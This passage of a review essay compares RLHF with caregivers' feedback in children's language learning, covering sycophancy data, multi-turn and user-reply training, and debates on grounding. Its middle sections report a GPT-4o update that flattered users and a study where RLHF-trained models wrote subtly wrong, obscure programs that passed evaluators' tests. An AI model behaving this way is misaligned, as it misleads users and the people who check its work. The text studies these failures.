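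### How strong the preference for agreement is

Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand, so pretraining or imitation of examples must have contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, also argue that people often overstate the role of human preferences, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user's claims, and whether those claims were valid.

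The first three columns of figures below show how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than, as much as, or less than the alternative. The last two columns show the "more" share minus the "less" share for two kinds of claim.

| Data | More | Same | Less | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
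| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. The exception in the table is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. These voters were also the closest to real addressees. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the voters' role may not be the cause, but it is a plausible one. Someone who asks about their own quarrel with a friend probably knows what they meant but may not welcome being told they were wrong.

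Training can also amplify a weak preference for agreement, as it did with "couch" and "sofa". Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, which corresponds to a reward 0.35 higher. If two answers differed only in how much they agreed with the user, and the model started out equally likely to give either, after training it would give the more agreeable one 67 per cent of the time with β at 0.5, and 97 per cent with β at 0.1. Real answers differ in other ways, and a reward for truth can counteract this preference, so these figures don't estimate how sycophantic any model will be.

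Sycophancy can also increase without approval from any user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small Llama model on the scores of automated judges whose criteria emphasised them. The model's inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than that of versions whose criteria played down the same values. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points without further training. A sycophantic answer therefore doesn't prove that raters rewarded sycophancy.

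### When users' approval misled OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had made several changes to the training, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

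Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This suggests that the trouble with RLHF is not simply that raters are onlookers. The people rating the answers had asked the questions themselves. Most had presumably understood the answers, yet their approval still helped to reward the wrong behaviour. However, OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

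### Approval for answers that people misunderstand

Misleading answers are a clearer case of communicative failure. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes between answers that are correct and answers that look correct to people. Since the reward depends on people's judgement, a model can get more reward by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate. To test this, the researchers compared evaluators' judgements with the correct labels before and after RLHF, and asked evaluators about the answers that had misled them.

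In the programming task, the evaluators wrote their own tests for the programs. After RLHF, models learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed all these tests. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for. The researchers used ordinary training practices to see whether the problem would arise without any deliberate reward for deception.

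For example, an evaluator might test a sorting program on three lists and approve it, believing that it sorts any list, although it silently drops repeated numbers. The evaluator has misinterpreted the program, so the approval signals success when communication has failed. The reduced readability also weakens the argument that people won't approve what they can't understand. They may well reject gibberish but still approve a program that is just obscure enough for them to miss its faults.

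A program failing its first test is more like a child getting juice instead of milk, because the mistake is obvious as soon as someone uses the program. The evaluators' tests were meant to expose mistakes this way, but they didn't work when a program's mistakes were outside what they covered.

### Caregivers who let mistakes pass

Caregivers and children give misleading signals too. A parent who is cooking may say "uh-huh" to a long story about a dog without following it, and a grandparent may praise a sentence that made no sense. Piaget complained in 1926 that an observer can't be sure whether children understand each other, because they have many ways of pretending to understand and sometimes pretend not to understand.

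Some of this isn't pretence. By Clark and Schaefer's standard, the listener has to understand well enough for current purposes, and the purpose of the dog story may just be to keep each other company. But a child who hears only "uh-huh" is still likely to think, wrongly, that the story was clear. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* explains that people in conversation assume they have understood each other until something such as "Huh?" suggests otherwise.

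A caregiver's praise resembles a rater's thumbs-up even more closely. Liu and colleagues' reward for warm replies made a small model's grammar worse, so caregivers' approval can mislead a learner too. Comparing a parent's most careful "what?" with a rater's most careless click would be unfair.

It is more useful to compare what happens after each kind of false approval. Suppose a child says "nana", meaning a grandmother, and the parent says "okay" and fetches a banana. The child's reaction exposes the mistake within a minute. If the parent misunderstands a story about a dog, nothing may ever expose the mistake. But children make so many requests that some misunderstandings will be exposed even if the parent often pretends to understand.

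A misunderstanding that keeps recurring is likely to be exposed eventually, even if each occurrence has only a small chance of exposing it. Suppose that each use of a word has a 5 per cent chance, independent of the other uses, of revealing that the parent has misunderstood it. The chance that 100 uses all fail to reveal it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the chance per use is zero, the misunderstanding is never revealed. That is roughly the position of a rater who misreads an answer, marks it as better and goes on to the next pair. Training then makes similar answers more common, and nothing that happens to those answers changes the original judgement.

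So the difference is a matter of degree in what people can do, but close to a difference in kind in how preferences are usually collected. Engineers could narrow it by asking for a judgement only after the rater had followed the recipe or used the program for a week, or by learning from what users say next. Asking addressees instead of onlookers wouldn't be enough if they still judged the response before anything could go wrong.

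Some mistakes would remain hard to expose. If a child agreed with everybody, the family would soon notice at dinner, where two people who disagree can hear the same answer. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and most of them couldn't see that it was telling someone else the opposite. The update's faults hadn't shown up in the reward, but OpenAI staff who were watching how people used the model saw them within two days of the full release and decided to withdraw it.

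## Training on whole conversations and on users' replies

A rater who marks an answer as better doesn't see what the user does with it. Engineers can change this by letting the conversation continue before anyone judges the answer, or by using the user's next reply as the judgement. Both changes bring training closer to a child's experience, because a child who asks for milk learns from the rest of the exchange whether the request worked.

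### A question that scores badly at first

Ordinary RLHF rewards each answer separately, as soon as the model gives it. The alternative is to reward the whole conversation for its outcome and to credit each answer for its effect on that outcome. The two methods can favour different answers.

Suppose a user types "Write Sam a note about Friday" without indicating whether the note should confirm or cancel. The model could guess and write a polite note cancelling, or it could reply, "Are you confirming or cancelling?" A rater who sees only this turn might score the note 0.7 and the question 0.3, because the question leaves the user without a note.

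Now suppose the conversation continues until the user has the right note, which is worth 1. Asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the time and effort the user spends answering. A wrong note subtracts 0.5, because the user has to read it, notice the mistake and explain it. If the model guesses right 60 per cent of the time, guessing scores an average of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8, and asking scores 0.9. The question scores 0.4 lower than the note on the first turn but 0.1 higher over the whole conversation.

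Asking is better than guessing only if answering the question takes the user less effort than correcting a wrong guess, multiplied by the chance that the guess is wrong. When correcting a wrong note takes five times as much effort as answering a question, guessing becomes better once the model is right more than 80 per cent of the time. If both took the same effort, the model should always guess.

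### Simulating the next few turns

To reward an answer for its consequences, engineers have to find out what they are. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this by simulation. After the model gives an answer $m$, another language model plays the user for the next few turns. The reward for $m$ is the average score of the conversations that follow:

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\, m,\, \text{later turns})\big].$$

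The score $R^*$ for a conversation is the sum of a measure of how well the final result fits the user's goal, a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read and write, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

In one example from Wu and colleagues, a simulated user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model wrote a program immediately, but the program also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The user objected, and the final program was still wrong. The model that Wu and colleagues trained first asked about such choices, and its final program passed every test.

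The researchers then scored the two opening replies in several ways. A helpfulness judge rated the premature program higher because it looked more complete. A reward for correctness alone gave both replies zero, since the program was wrong and the question wasn't a program. Rewards based on the simulated conversations were much higher for the question than for the program, especially when the conversations ran for two or three turns.

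Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent, and the share of programming problems solved from 11 to 13 per cent. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 18.5 per cent in task performance, is relative to these low starting points.

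The stronger evidence that training with simulated users helps real ones comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with one of the assistants, over at least eight turns. Those who used the newly trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than those who used the ordinary one, and took 10.4 per cent less time. One participant praised the questions for "making you think of things you never thought of", though another complained of having to repeat information.

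In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) looked only one exchange ahead but simulated several users for each request. The requests were questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have more than one reasonable answer. "Football", for instance, means different sports to different people. Each simulated user had one of the answers in mind and replied to the model's clarifying question accordingly. The model then answered, and the clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected.

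The table shows how well the models' answers matched the expected ones, from 0 to 100. All the models first learned to ask questions by imitating examples. Some were then trained further with an existing reward model, which had been trained on 3.8 million ordinary preferences. Others were trained further with the simulated users' results.

| Model | Imitation only | Ordinary reward model added | Simulated users' results added |
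|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The ordinary reward model did not reliably identify which questions were worth asking. But the comparison somewhat favours the simulated users, because their results are close to what the test measured, while the reward model had learned from preferences about all kinds of answers.

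### Comparing whole conversations

Engineers can collect preferences between complete conversations instead of estimating the effect of each answer. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) that a rater often can't judge an answer without seeing the rest of the conversation. To know whether a chatbot should have asked for details, the rater has to see how the user responded and what the chatbot did with the response. Their other example is a seller who names a very high price, which may look like a mistake until the buyer agrees to pay more than they otherwise would have.

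A single preference now covers a whole conversation, so after a ten-turn lesson it is hard for the learner to work out which turns led to the preference. The usual remedy, which Lang and colleagues adopt, is to train a second network to predict, from the conversation so far, how well the finished conversation will compare with others. If a turn leads to a better result than the network predicted, training makes that turn more probable.

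To test this, they trained one model to play a teacher, while another played a student who might like discussion, lectures or hands-on activities. The teacher had to discover which. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences in place of human raters. With models of 3 billion weights, Gemini rated lessons from a teacher trained on whole conversations above those from a teacher trained turn by turn in 82 per cent of comparisons, but with models of 770 million weights it did so in only 55 per cent.

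Lang and colleagues got better results by dropping the single score that the Bradley–Terry rule assigns to each conversation. Such scores can't represent circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their method compares conversations from the same model with each other and looks for a way of talking that no alternative would beat on average. Teachers trained this way beat those trained turn by turn in 72 per cent of comparisons with the smaller models and more than 90 per cent with the larger.

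In another experiment, the model sold cars, and its reward was the price. A model that learned only which of two conversations ended in the better sale averaged 57.1, compared with 58.4 for one that learned from the prices. A learner can therefore do well with very little information per conversation if it can have a great many conversations.

In the teaching experiment, the model being trained is the teacher. It learns to identify what a student needs, so its role is closer to the caregiver's in language acquisition than to the child's.

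### Do models ask when they don't understand?

A model that asks "confirming or cancelling?" is also in the caregiver's position in the milk example, as a listener whose question shows the user that the request wasn't clear enough. Ordinary models rarely ask such questions. Wu and colleagues tested models on questions about short passages, including some questions that people had labelled ambiguous. GPT-4o, released in 2024, asked for clarification on 15 per cent of the ambiguous questions. The Llama model did so on 16 per cent before the new training and 53 per cent after it.

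The training also made the Llama model ask for clarification more often when the question was clear, on 28 per cent of those questions instead of 10. GPT-4o did so on only 4 per cent. GPT-4o was about 3.5 times as likely to ask after an ambiguous question as after a clear one, while the newly trained Llama model was only 1.9 times as likely, so a request for clarification from the Llama model is weaker evidence than one from GPT-4o that something was unclear.

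A model that asks only some of the time may also use different criteria from a person's. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that could either ask or answer. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than the 52.1 per cent for random choices. It was clearly better than chance at answering directly when its answer would have been right, so it had learned something about when a question would help it answer, but much less about when people would find a request unclear.

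The reason models ask so few clarifying questions is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues speculate that rating causes this, because a rater comparing a complete answer with a question may prefer the answer even when it rests on a guess. The example of the note to Sam fits this explanation. But models may have acquired the habit earlier, from articles and websites, which don't include questions about what the reader meant. Researchers could separate these explanations by counting how often the same model asks for clarification before and after ordinary preference training.

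Telling a model to ask questions isn't a good substitute for training. In the writing study, people who used a model with such instructions took longer than those who used a model trained on simulated conversations. One person using the instructed model said it "asked me the same questions over and over", whereas a caregiver who says "hm?" has usually listened to the child.

### What users say next

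Simulated users stand in for real users, whose replies to chatbots already exist in large quantities. The idea of learning from such replies is older than RLHF for chatbots. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (2016) proposed that almost any reply from a conversation partner contains information about how to use language, even if the partner isn't trying to teach. The paper's model learned by predicting how a teacher would respond to its answers, and this gave promising results even without a reward. A child could learn the same way, by trying to predict which of its sentences will draw a "hm?"

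Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in a public collection of a million conversations between people and 25 chatbots. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations in which the user had replied at least once. Excluding those that were offensive or not in English left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent from family conversation.

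| The user's reply | Example | Cases | What a caregiver might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 | "Your shoes. Bring me your shoes." |
| Asks for something missing | "Was it like that?" | 24 | "Which dog?" |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted…" | 18 | "No, that's a cow." |
| Points out an error | "That's incorrect" | 13 | "No." |
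| Approves or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 | "That's right." |

Only nine cases were positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a chatbot may get the user a better answer, while thanking it achieves little. In a family, acknowledgements such as "okay" take almost no effort and keep the conversation going. So a model learning from users' replies would get many complaints and few signs that it had been clear.

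Most satisfied users probably say nothing. About two-thirds of the million conversations ended after a single answer. Some of these users must have got what they wanted and others must have given up, but the transcripts don't show which. It is similarly ambiguous when a parent doesn't say "hm?", although a child who asks for milk can also see whether it arrives.

Even explicit feedback is hard to identify. When a second person read 68 of the same conversations, the two readers agreed well beyond chance on where there was feedback, but not perfectly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a language model search for feedback. In the conversations they had read themselves, the model marked 134 passages, of which 58 (43 per cent) matched the human labels. It missed 43 of the 101 cases that people had labelled. Some of its mistakes were debatable, such as a follow-up question that could be either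 a complaint or a new request.

The model marked 173,859 passages in the full collection as feedback. If it was right 43 per cent of the time there too, about 75,000 of them were genuine feedback, which users gave without being paid. That total is more than twice the number of prompts for which OpenAI's contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT.

### How much the replies taught

To test whether the feedback was useful, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained models on about 8,000 answers that users had apparently approved of. For the largest model, with 7 billion weights, a person preferred the trained version's answers to the original pretrained model's 77 per cent of the time.

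Users' approval accounted for little of this improvement. The original model had never learned to chat, so almost any examples of chatting would have helped. When the researchers trained the same model on random answers from the collection, GPT-4 preferred the result to the original 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the approved answers. With two other automatic judges, the gap between random and approved answers was four and six percentage points. Adding answers that users had called wrong, as examples to avoid, gained another one to three points.

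A few points is still a real gain from such noisy data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that traces a complaint to particular words in the answer, and methods like this could increase the gain.

Learning from these replies also differs from a child's learning because the answers that users praised or criticised came from 25 other chatbots, not from the model in the experiment. This is rather like teaching one child from recordings of what other parents said to other children. It can work, as Liu and colleagues' rewards from old transcripts show, but it gives the learner no information about its own errors.

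### Closer to "hm?" than to a recast

Users' replies are perhaps the closest thing in chatbot training to a caregiver's clarification requests. They come from the model's conversation partner, in response to a particular answer, and usually because that person wants something. A user who rephrases a request shows that the exchange has failed without explaining why, much as a caregiver does by asking "what?"

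A user who writes "Actually, I wanted…" has usually understood the answer and seen that the model misunderstood the request. The reply is feedback on the model's comprehension, like a parent's reaction when a child is asked for shoes and brings a hat. Such feedback teaches a child more about what other people's words mean than about how to form sentences.

Recasts are harder to match in users' replies, because a user who corrects a chatbot usually corrects its content rather than its grammar. The closest equivalent is a parent telling a child that the animal she called a horse is a cow. Edited drafts are still closer to recasts than these replies are.

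Users also have few grammatical errors to recast, because chatbots rarely make them. If a model said "he goed", some users would probably reply with "he went". The small models that researchers build to resemble children do make such errors, so they are better suited to studying learning from recasts.

### Teaching small models to converse

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on an amount of text closer to what a child hears, usually 10 million or 100 million words. Some entrants have added a stage in which the model interacts with a larger one, and this has worked well when the smaller model only has to perform alone.

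In *Once Upon a Time*, Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025) had a small model tell stories, which a larger model scored for readability, coherence and creativity. A small model that had read 90 million words and then practised storytelling, with only a million words of input, scored higher than one that had read 500 million words without practising. The larger model provided both the reward and the final scores, so the small model may have adapted partly to how the larger model scores stories. The small model's knowledge of grammar hardly changed with practice.

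Conversation is harder because a reply can be good on its own but unrelated to what came before. Levandovsky, Manaseryan and Kennington (2025), in *Learning to Speak Like a Child*, found this when they rewarded a model for sounding like a toddler. The reward, which depended only on the model's own words, soon exceeded 90 per cent of its maximum, but the output was nonsense. They added a reward for replies that made sense after the caregiver's question, and later one for suitable length. The model then started inserting words like "mommy" and "diaper" where they didn't belong.

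In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give contingent replies, which depend on the previous turn. Their system, ContingentChat, starts with a model that was trained on 100 million words and writes fairly grammatical English but converses badly. When they asked an early version what it liked to do in summer, it replied, "What's the matter?"

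In the additional training, the small model continued a telephone conversation, and a larger Llama model wrote a better continuation. The small model then learned to prefer the larger one's version. This looks something like a recast, since the learner gets an improved version of its own turn. But the researchers told the larger model not to copy, so the improved version could say something quite different.

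Salhan and colleagues report that the trained models' replies became more grammatical and more cohesive, meaning that their sentences were better linked together. People who read ten of the resulting conversations passed the better models on grammar and cohesion, but passed none of the models on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness or coherence. The larger model's side of the conversations failed on the same four points, so either the standard was very demanding or a rambling partner makes it hard for anyone to converse well.

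It is difficult to say how much the interaction improved the learner's grammar. After the same kind of training, a model that could process 1,024 tokens at a time scored 75.7 per cent on BLiMP, the test of English grammar, and one that could process 4,096 scored 55.6 per cent. Because this technical setting affected scores so much, small differences in score are weak evidence that one training method works better than another.

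### Real replies and artificial rewards

If models converse badly because they were trained on too little conversation, training them only on conversation might help. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a small model on 10 million words of talk between children and caregivers, in groups of three consecutive turns. In one group, a child says "all gone", the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again.

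The researchers tested whether the model could tell a child's real reply to a caregiver from a random utterance of the same length. It chose correctly 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for a model trained on a broader mixture of text. Guessing would give 50 per cent. But on BLiMP it scored 56 per cent, while the other model scored 72 per cent.

The researchers then tried several kinds of further training. Direct preference optimisation with 18,000 pairs of real and random replies raised the score on the conversation test to 68.4 per cent. When a larger Llama model wrote the good replies in place of real children, the score rose only to 64.9 per cent. The researchers also trained the model on its own replies using four different rewards, including one for similarity to a reply from Llama and one based on another model's rating of quality. All four rewards lowered the score,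 to between 60.6 and 63.7 per cent. None of the further training improved the model's grammar.

The apparent advantage of real conversation over artificial rewards comes from an uneven comparison, because the successful method trained on exactly the kind of pair used in the test. That method also involved no feedback in the ordinary sense, since the learner produced no utterances during training and nobody responded to it. It was given examples in which one child's words fitted the conversation and another's didn't, which is closer to overhearing.

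The rewards depended on what the learner said, but some were poor measures of how well it had replied. If Llama answered the question about the kitty with "under the bed", a learner that answered "all gone" would get almost no reward for word overlap because the two replies share no words, although a mother would understand "all gone" immediately. Padovani and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the learner's answer with a single reply could steer the model in the wrong direction. They describe the work as a pilot and didn't search extensively for the best training settings. A reward based on whether the mother could carry on the conversation would be a fairer test of communicative feedback.

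### Partners who adapt

The methods in this section capture much of what a rater's click leaves out. They take into account what happens after an answer, and some let the person who received the answer judge whether it worked. But the model's conversation partner is still unlike those a child usually has.

A simulated user is too cooperative in some respects. In their tests, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answer the user was supposed to want, and it replied to questions accordingly. Real users often don't know exactly what they want, get bored, or close the window. If the simulator tolerates more questions than they would, training will penalize questions too little and produce a model that asks too many. Researchers have begun to study the simulators themselves, as in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

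Real users' replies change the model's weights only later, if at all. Someone who writes "No, I wanted the short version" will probably get a shorter answer, since the model can read the complaint without any change to its weights. This is like a child's second attempt after "hm?". Any later update also includes replies from thousands of people, some of whom wanted the long version. Pooling averages out careless replies, but it also averages out the differences between people, whereas a child mostly needs to be understood by the same few. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest using feedback during the conversation itself, partly because people would then have more reason to give it.

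A caregiver also changes as the child learns, for instance by no longer accepting "need milk". Salhan and colleagues tried to imitate this with a teacher whose language grew more difficult over five stages, and they also ran the stages in reverse. Both learners averaged 30.7 on the standard tests, though the one that started with easier language did better on measures of cohesion. But the teacher followed a fixed timetable, regardless of the learner's progress. Xu and colleagues' simulated parent, a language model, did respond to what the learner had just said, but its weights stayed the same throughout their conversations.

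## Whether feedback must come from someone with a shared goal

Someone could agree that a user's reply is better feedback than a rater's click and still think that both lack the most important thing, a goal shared with the learner. When a child asks for milk and a parent says "hm?", both of them want the parent to understand the request. If feedback teaches meaning only when it comes from someone who shares the learner's goal, more detailed feedback won't help a model whose partner is absent or indifferent. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

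1. Caregivers' feedback teaches children meaning because child and caregiver are both trying to get the same thing understood.
2. In RLHF, the model and the rater have no common aim of this kind.
3. Without one, feedback can only fit the model's outputs to what people approve of.
4. So RLHF can't supply what caregivers' feedback supplies.

The argument for a shared goal is about meaning, not grammar. Liu and colleagues' small models produced more grammatical sentences when trained with rewards derived from old transcripts, so feedback can improve a learner's grammar even when nobody present is trying to understand the learner.

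### What a common aim contributes

For the first premise, Beuls and Van Eecke rely on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who in 2003 attributed language learning to two sets of skills. Intention reading is working out what someone is trying to communicate, and it includes sharing attention and directing it by pointing. Pattern finding is noticing what different occasions have in common, as with "bear gone" and "ball gone". Each helps the other. For example, a child who has learned "bear" can use the word to work out what a parent means by "gimme bear".

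In Herbert Clark's account of conversation, speaker and listener achieve understanding together. Eve Clark's account of recasts, developed with Chouinard, depends on similar cooperation, because the child has to take the adult to be saying what the child meant.

Parent and child need to share the goal of understanding each other, but they needn't want the same outcome. If a child asks for milk and the parent says "No, you've already brushed your teeth," the child gets no milk but learns that the request was clear. Skinner would have called this an unreinforced request. In RLHF, a low reward doesn't show whether an answer was clear but unwelcome or made no sense.

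A parent's wish to understand affects the child only through what the parent does. If a babysitter who didn't care what the child meant responded exactly as the parent would, saying "hm?" at the same moments, the child would presumably learn just as much, provided it believed the babysitter was trying to understand. A child who thought the babysitter said "hm?" at random would have no reason to try again. A shared goal therefore seems to help because people who want to understand usually give better feedback, and because learners make better use of feedback from people they think want to understand.

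A shared goal doesn't guarantee that the child learns the right meaning. Beuls and Van Eecke describe a Flemish toddler who heard adults say "goed weekend" ("have a good weekend") when leaving the day-care centre. The toddler began saying it at home before leaving the room for a few minutes. The parents presumably understood that the child was saying goodbye, so each exchange succeeded and the child had no reason to connect the phrase with Saturday and Sunday.

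Babies also learn from responses before they plausibly have anything to communicate. The eight-month-olds in Goldstein, King and West's experiment babbled more, and better, when their mothers smiled in response to their sounds. Even if the babies were trying to communicate, their mothers smiled because the experimenters had told them when to, not because they had understood. A defender can keep the first premise by applying it only to meaning, since babbling has none. But the conclusion must then be weaker too, because RLHF might still supply some of what caregivers' feedback does.

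### A rater who needs the answer

The second premise fits the InstructGPT contractors, who mostly judged answers to other people's requests, but it fits other raters less well. Suppose a Chatbot Arena voter asks how to turn off the water supply because water is coming through the kitchen ceiling. That voter needs to understand the answer more urgently than most parents need to understand a child's story about a dog.

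Whether the model shares the voter's aim depends on what having an aim requires. If it requires wanting something, many people will say that a language model has no aims, in which case the premise is true. But the premise would also be true of a model that spent three years with a devoted caregiver who replied to everything it said. The objection would then be to the model rather than to RLHF, and the differences between raters and caregivers wouldn't matter.

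On a less demanding view, two parties share a goal if the same outcome counts as success for both. Engineers can arrange this, as in an experiment by Botoko Ekila and colleagues that Beuls and Van Eecke describe. Ten artificial agents started without any words and learned to talk about geometric objects. In each round, a speaker had to draw a listener's attention to one object among three to ten, using a word it knew or inventing one, such as "demoxu". The listener pointed to the object it took the word to mean, or signalled that it hadn't understood. The speaker then indicated whether the listener was right and pointed to the correct object.

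After a success, both agents strengthened their link between the word and that kind of object. After a failure, the speaker weakened its link, and the listener adjusted its link or learned the word from the object the speaker had pointed to. The agents succeeded about 90 per cent of the time after 50,000 rounds and 99.5 per cent after a million. Each agent represented a word's meaning by measurable features such as colour and area, which tied the words to objects and not just to other words.

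Few people would say that these agents wanted anything. Their shared goal was a rule that made each agent's learning depend on whether the listener found the right object. Ordinary RLHF has no such rule. The model's reward depends on a person's vote, but someone who asks how to turn off the water may vote on the answer before trying it. The reward is then the same whether or not the answer works.

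### How selection might produce meaning

The third premise assumes a process that only fits outputs to approval can't give them meaning. But evolution fitted frogs to their ponds without any aim, and many philosophers think it gave states of the frog's brain meaning. Cojocariu (2026) describes the standard example in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, where a fly crosses a frog's field of view, cells in the frog's eye fire, and its tongue strikes. Frogs have these cells today because their ancestors' cells fired at flies, while frogs whose cells fired at shadows went hungry.

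On the dominant philosophical theory of biological functions, a part's function is whatever it did in the past that explains why it still exists. The heart's function is to pump blood, and the function of the frog's cells is to detect flies. If the cells fire at a shadow, they fail at this function, so in a sense they are wrong. Representing something requires being able to be wrong about it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this theory to language models. They start with a puzzle from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese. A language model trained on text seems to be in the same position, learning how words relate to each other but not what they are about.

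Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world if they meet two conditions. A state has to carry information about something in the world, and the model's history must have selected the state because it carried that information. Text helps with the first condition because the people who wrote it see, handle and talk about real things. For the second, they point to RLHF, because raters judge answers partly on truthfulness, and whether an answer is true depends on more than language.

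Suppose a model sometimes says that the capital of Australia is Canberra and sometimes that it is Sydney, and raters prefer the first answer because it is true. Training then strengthens whatever internal state leads the model to say "Canberra". On the selection theory, that state now has the function of getting a fact about Australia right, and the model misrepresents Australia if it later says "Sydney". Approval shaped the outputs, as the third premise says, but that approval depended on a fact about Australia.

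Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand language, know what they mean or perform linguistic acts. A model could therefore have states about milk without trying to make anyone understand a request for milk. If the selection theory is right, the third premise is false when "meaning" refers to a state being about something. It could still be true of what a speaker means by saying something.

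### What approval selects for

Raters reward what they believe to be true, so training may select for agreement with their beliefs rather than for truth. Suppose raters are right in 90 of 100 comparisons. A model that always gave the true answer would win 90 of them, while one that always gave the answer raters believed would win all 100. Training would probably favor the second model, at least if the model can distinguish what is true from what raters believe.

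Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that representation doesn't require accuracy. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, and their alarm still represents a predator. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an animal that flees from a shadow gains nothing on that occasion, whereas a model that repeats a rater's misconception gets the full reward.

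In a blog post after the paper's publication in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the content of a model's states is partly or wholly "alien". A model might track whatever mattered for its reward without dividing up the world as people do. For example, it might track whether a careful non-expert would accept an answer, which is different from whether the answer is true, though the two would usually coincide.

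Automatic checks, such as tests of whether a program runs correctly, avoid the raters' misconceptions. If the selection theory is right, a test suite is therefore a better source of meaning in programming than a sympathetic reader, even though the test suite shares no goals with anyone. The shared-goal argument, by contrast, implies that this kind of training is the most impoverished.

Cojocariu rejects the whole approach. He argues that the theory's credibility comes from the case of animals, which were selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas training selects language models for producing adequate language. In his view, any connection the model has with the world comes only through the raters. A child learning the word "cat", by contrast, is already connected to cats through seeing, touching and hearing them, and attaches the word to that experience.

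Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and rely on what others say about it, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Relying on others therefore can't be the problem by itself. But these people have handled metal and have been ill, while a model trained on text depends on other people's reports for everything. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept in their post that this complete dependence is a substantial difference from the biological case.

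Even if Cojocariu is right, his objection gives little support to the shared-goal argument. His example of a mind firmly connected with the world is a cat tracking a mouse, and the cat and the mouse share no goal. In his view, the model lacks experience, and a rater who shared its goals couldn't provide that either.

### Words that refer without any feedback

Some philosophers think that a word can be about something without selection or feedback. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts the claim to a friend. His message is a false claim about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel.

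If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the pattern wouldn't be about anybody. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to the word's history. Luke got "Peano" from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano, while the ants did not. A language model got the name from that community's text, so its word may refer to Peano too. They don't claim to have proved that it does, because the answer depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community.

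Luke received no feedback. If his case generalizes, words can refer without a shared goal, a rater or a reward, so reference doesn't require RLHF. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion, more tentatively, about some of what models learn in pretraining. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop internal states that track the pieces' positions, because tracking them helps it predict the next move.

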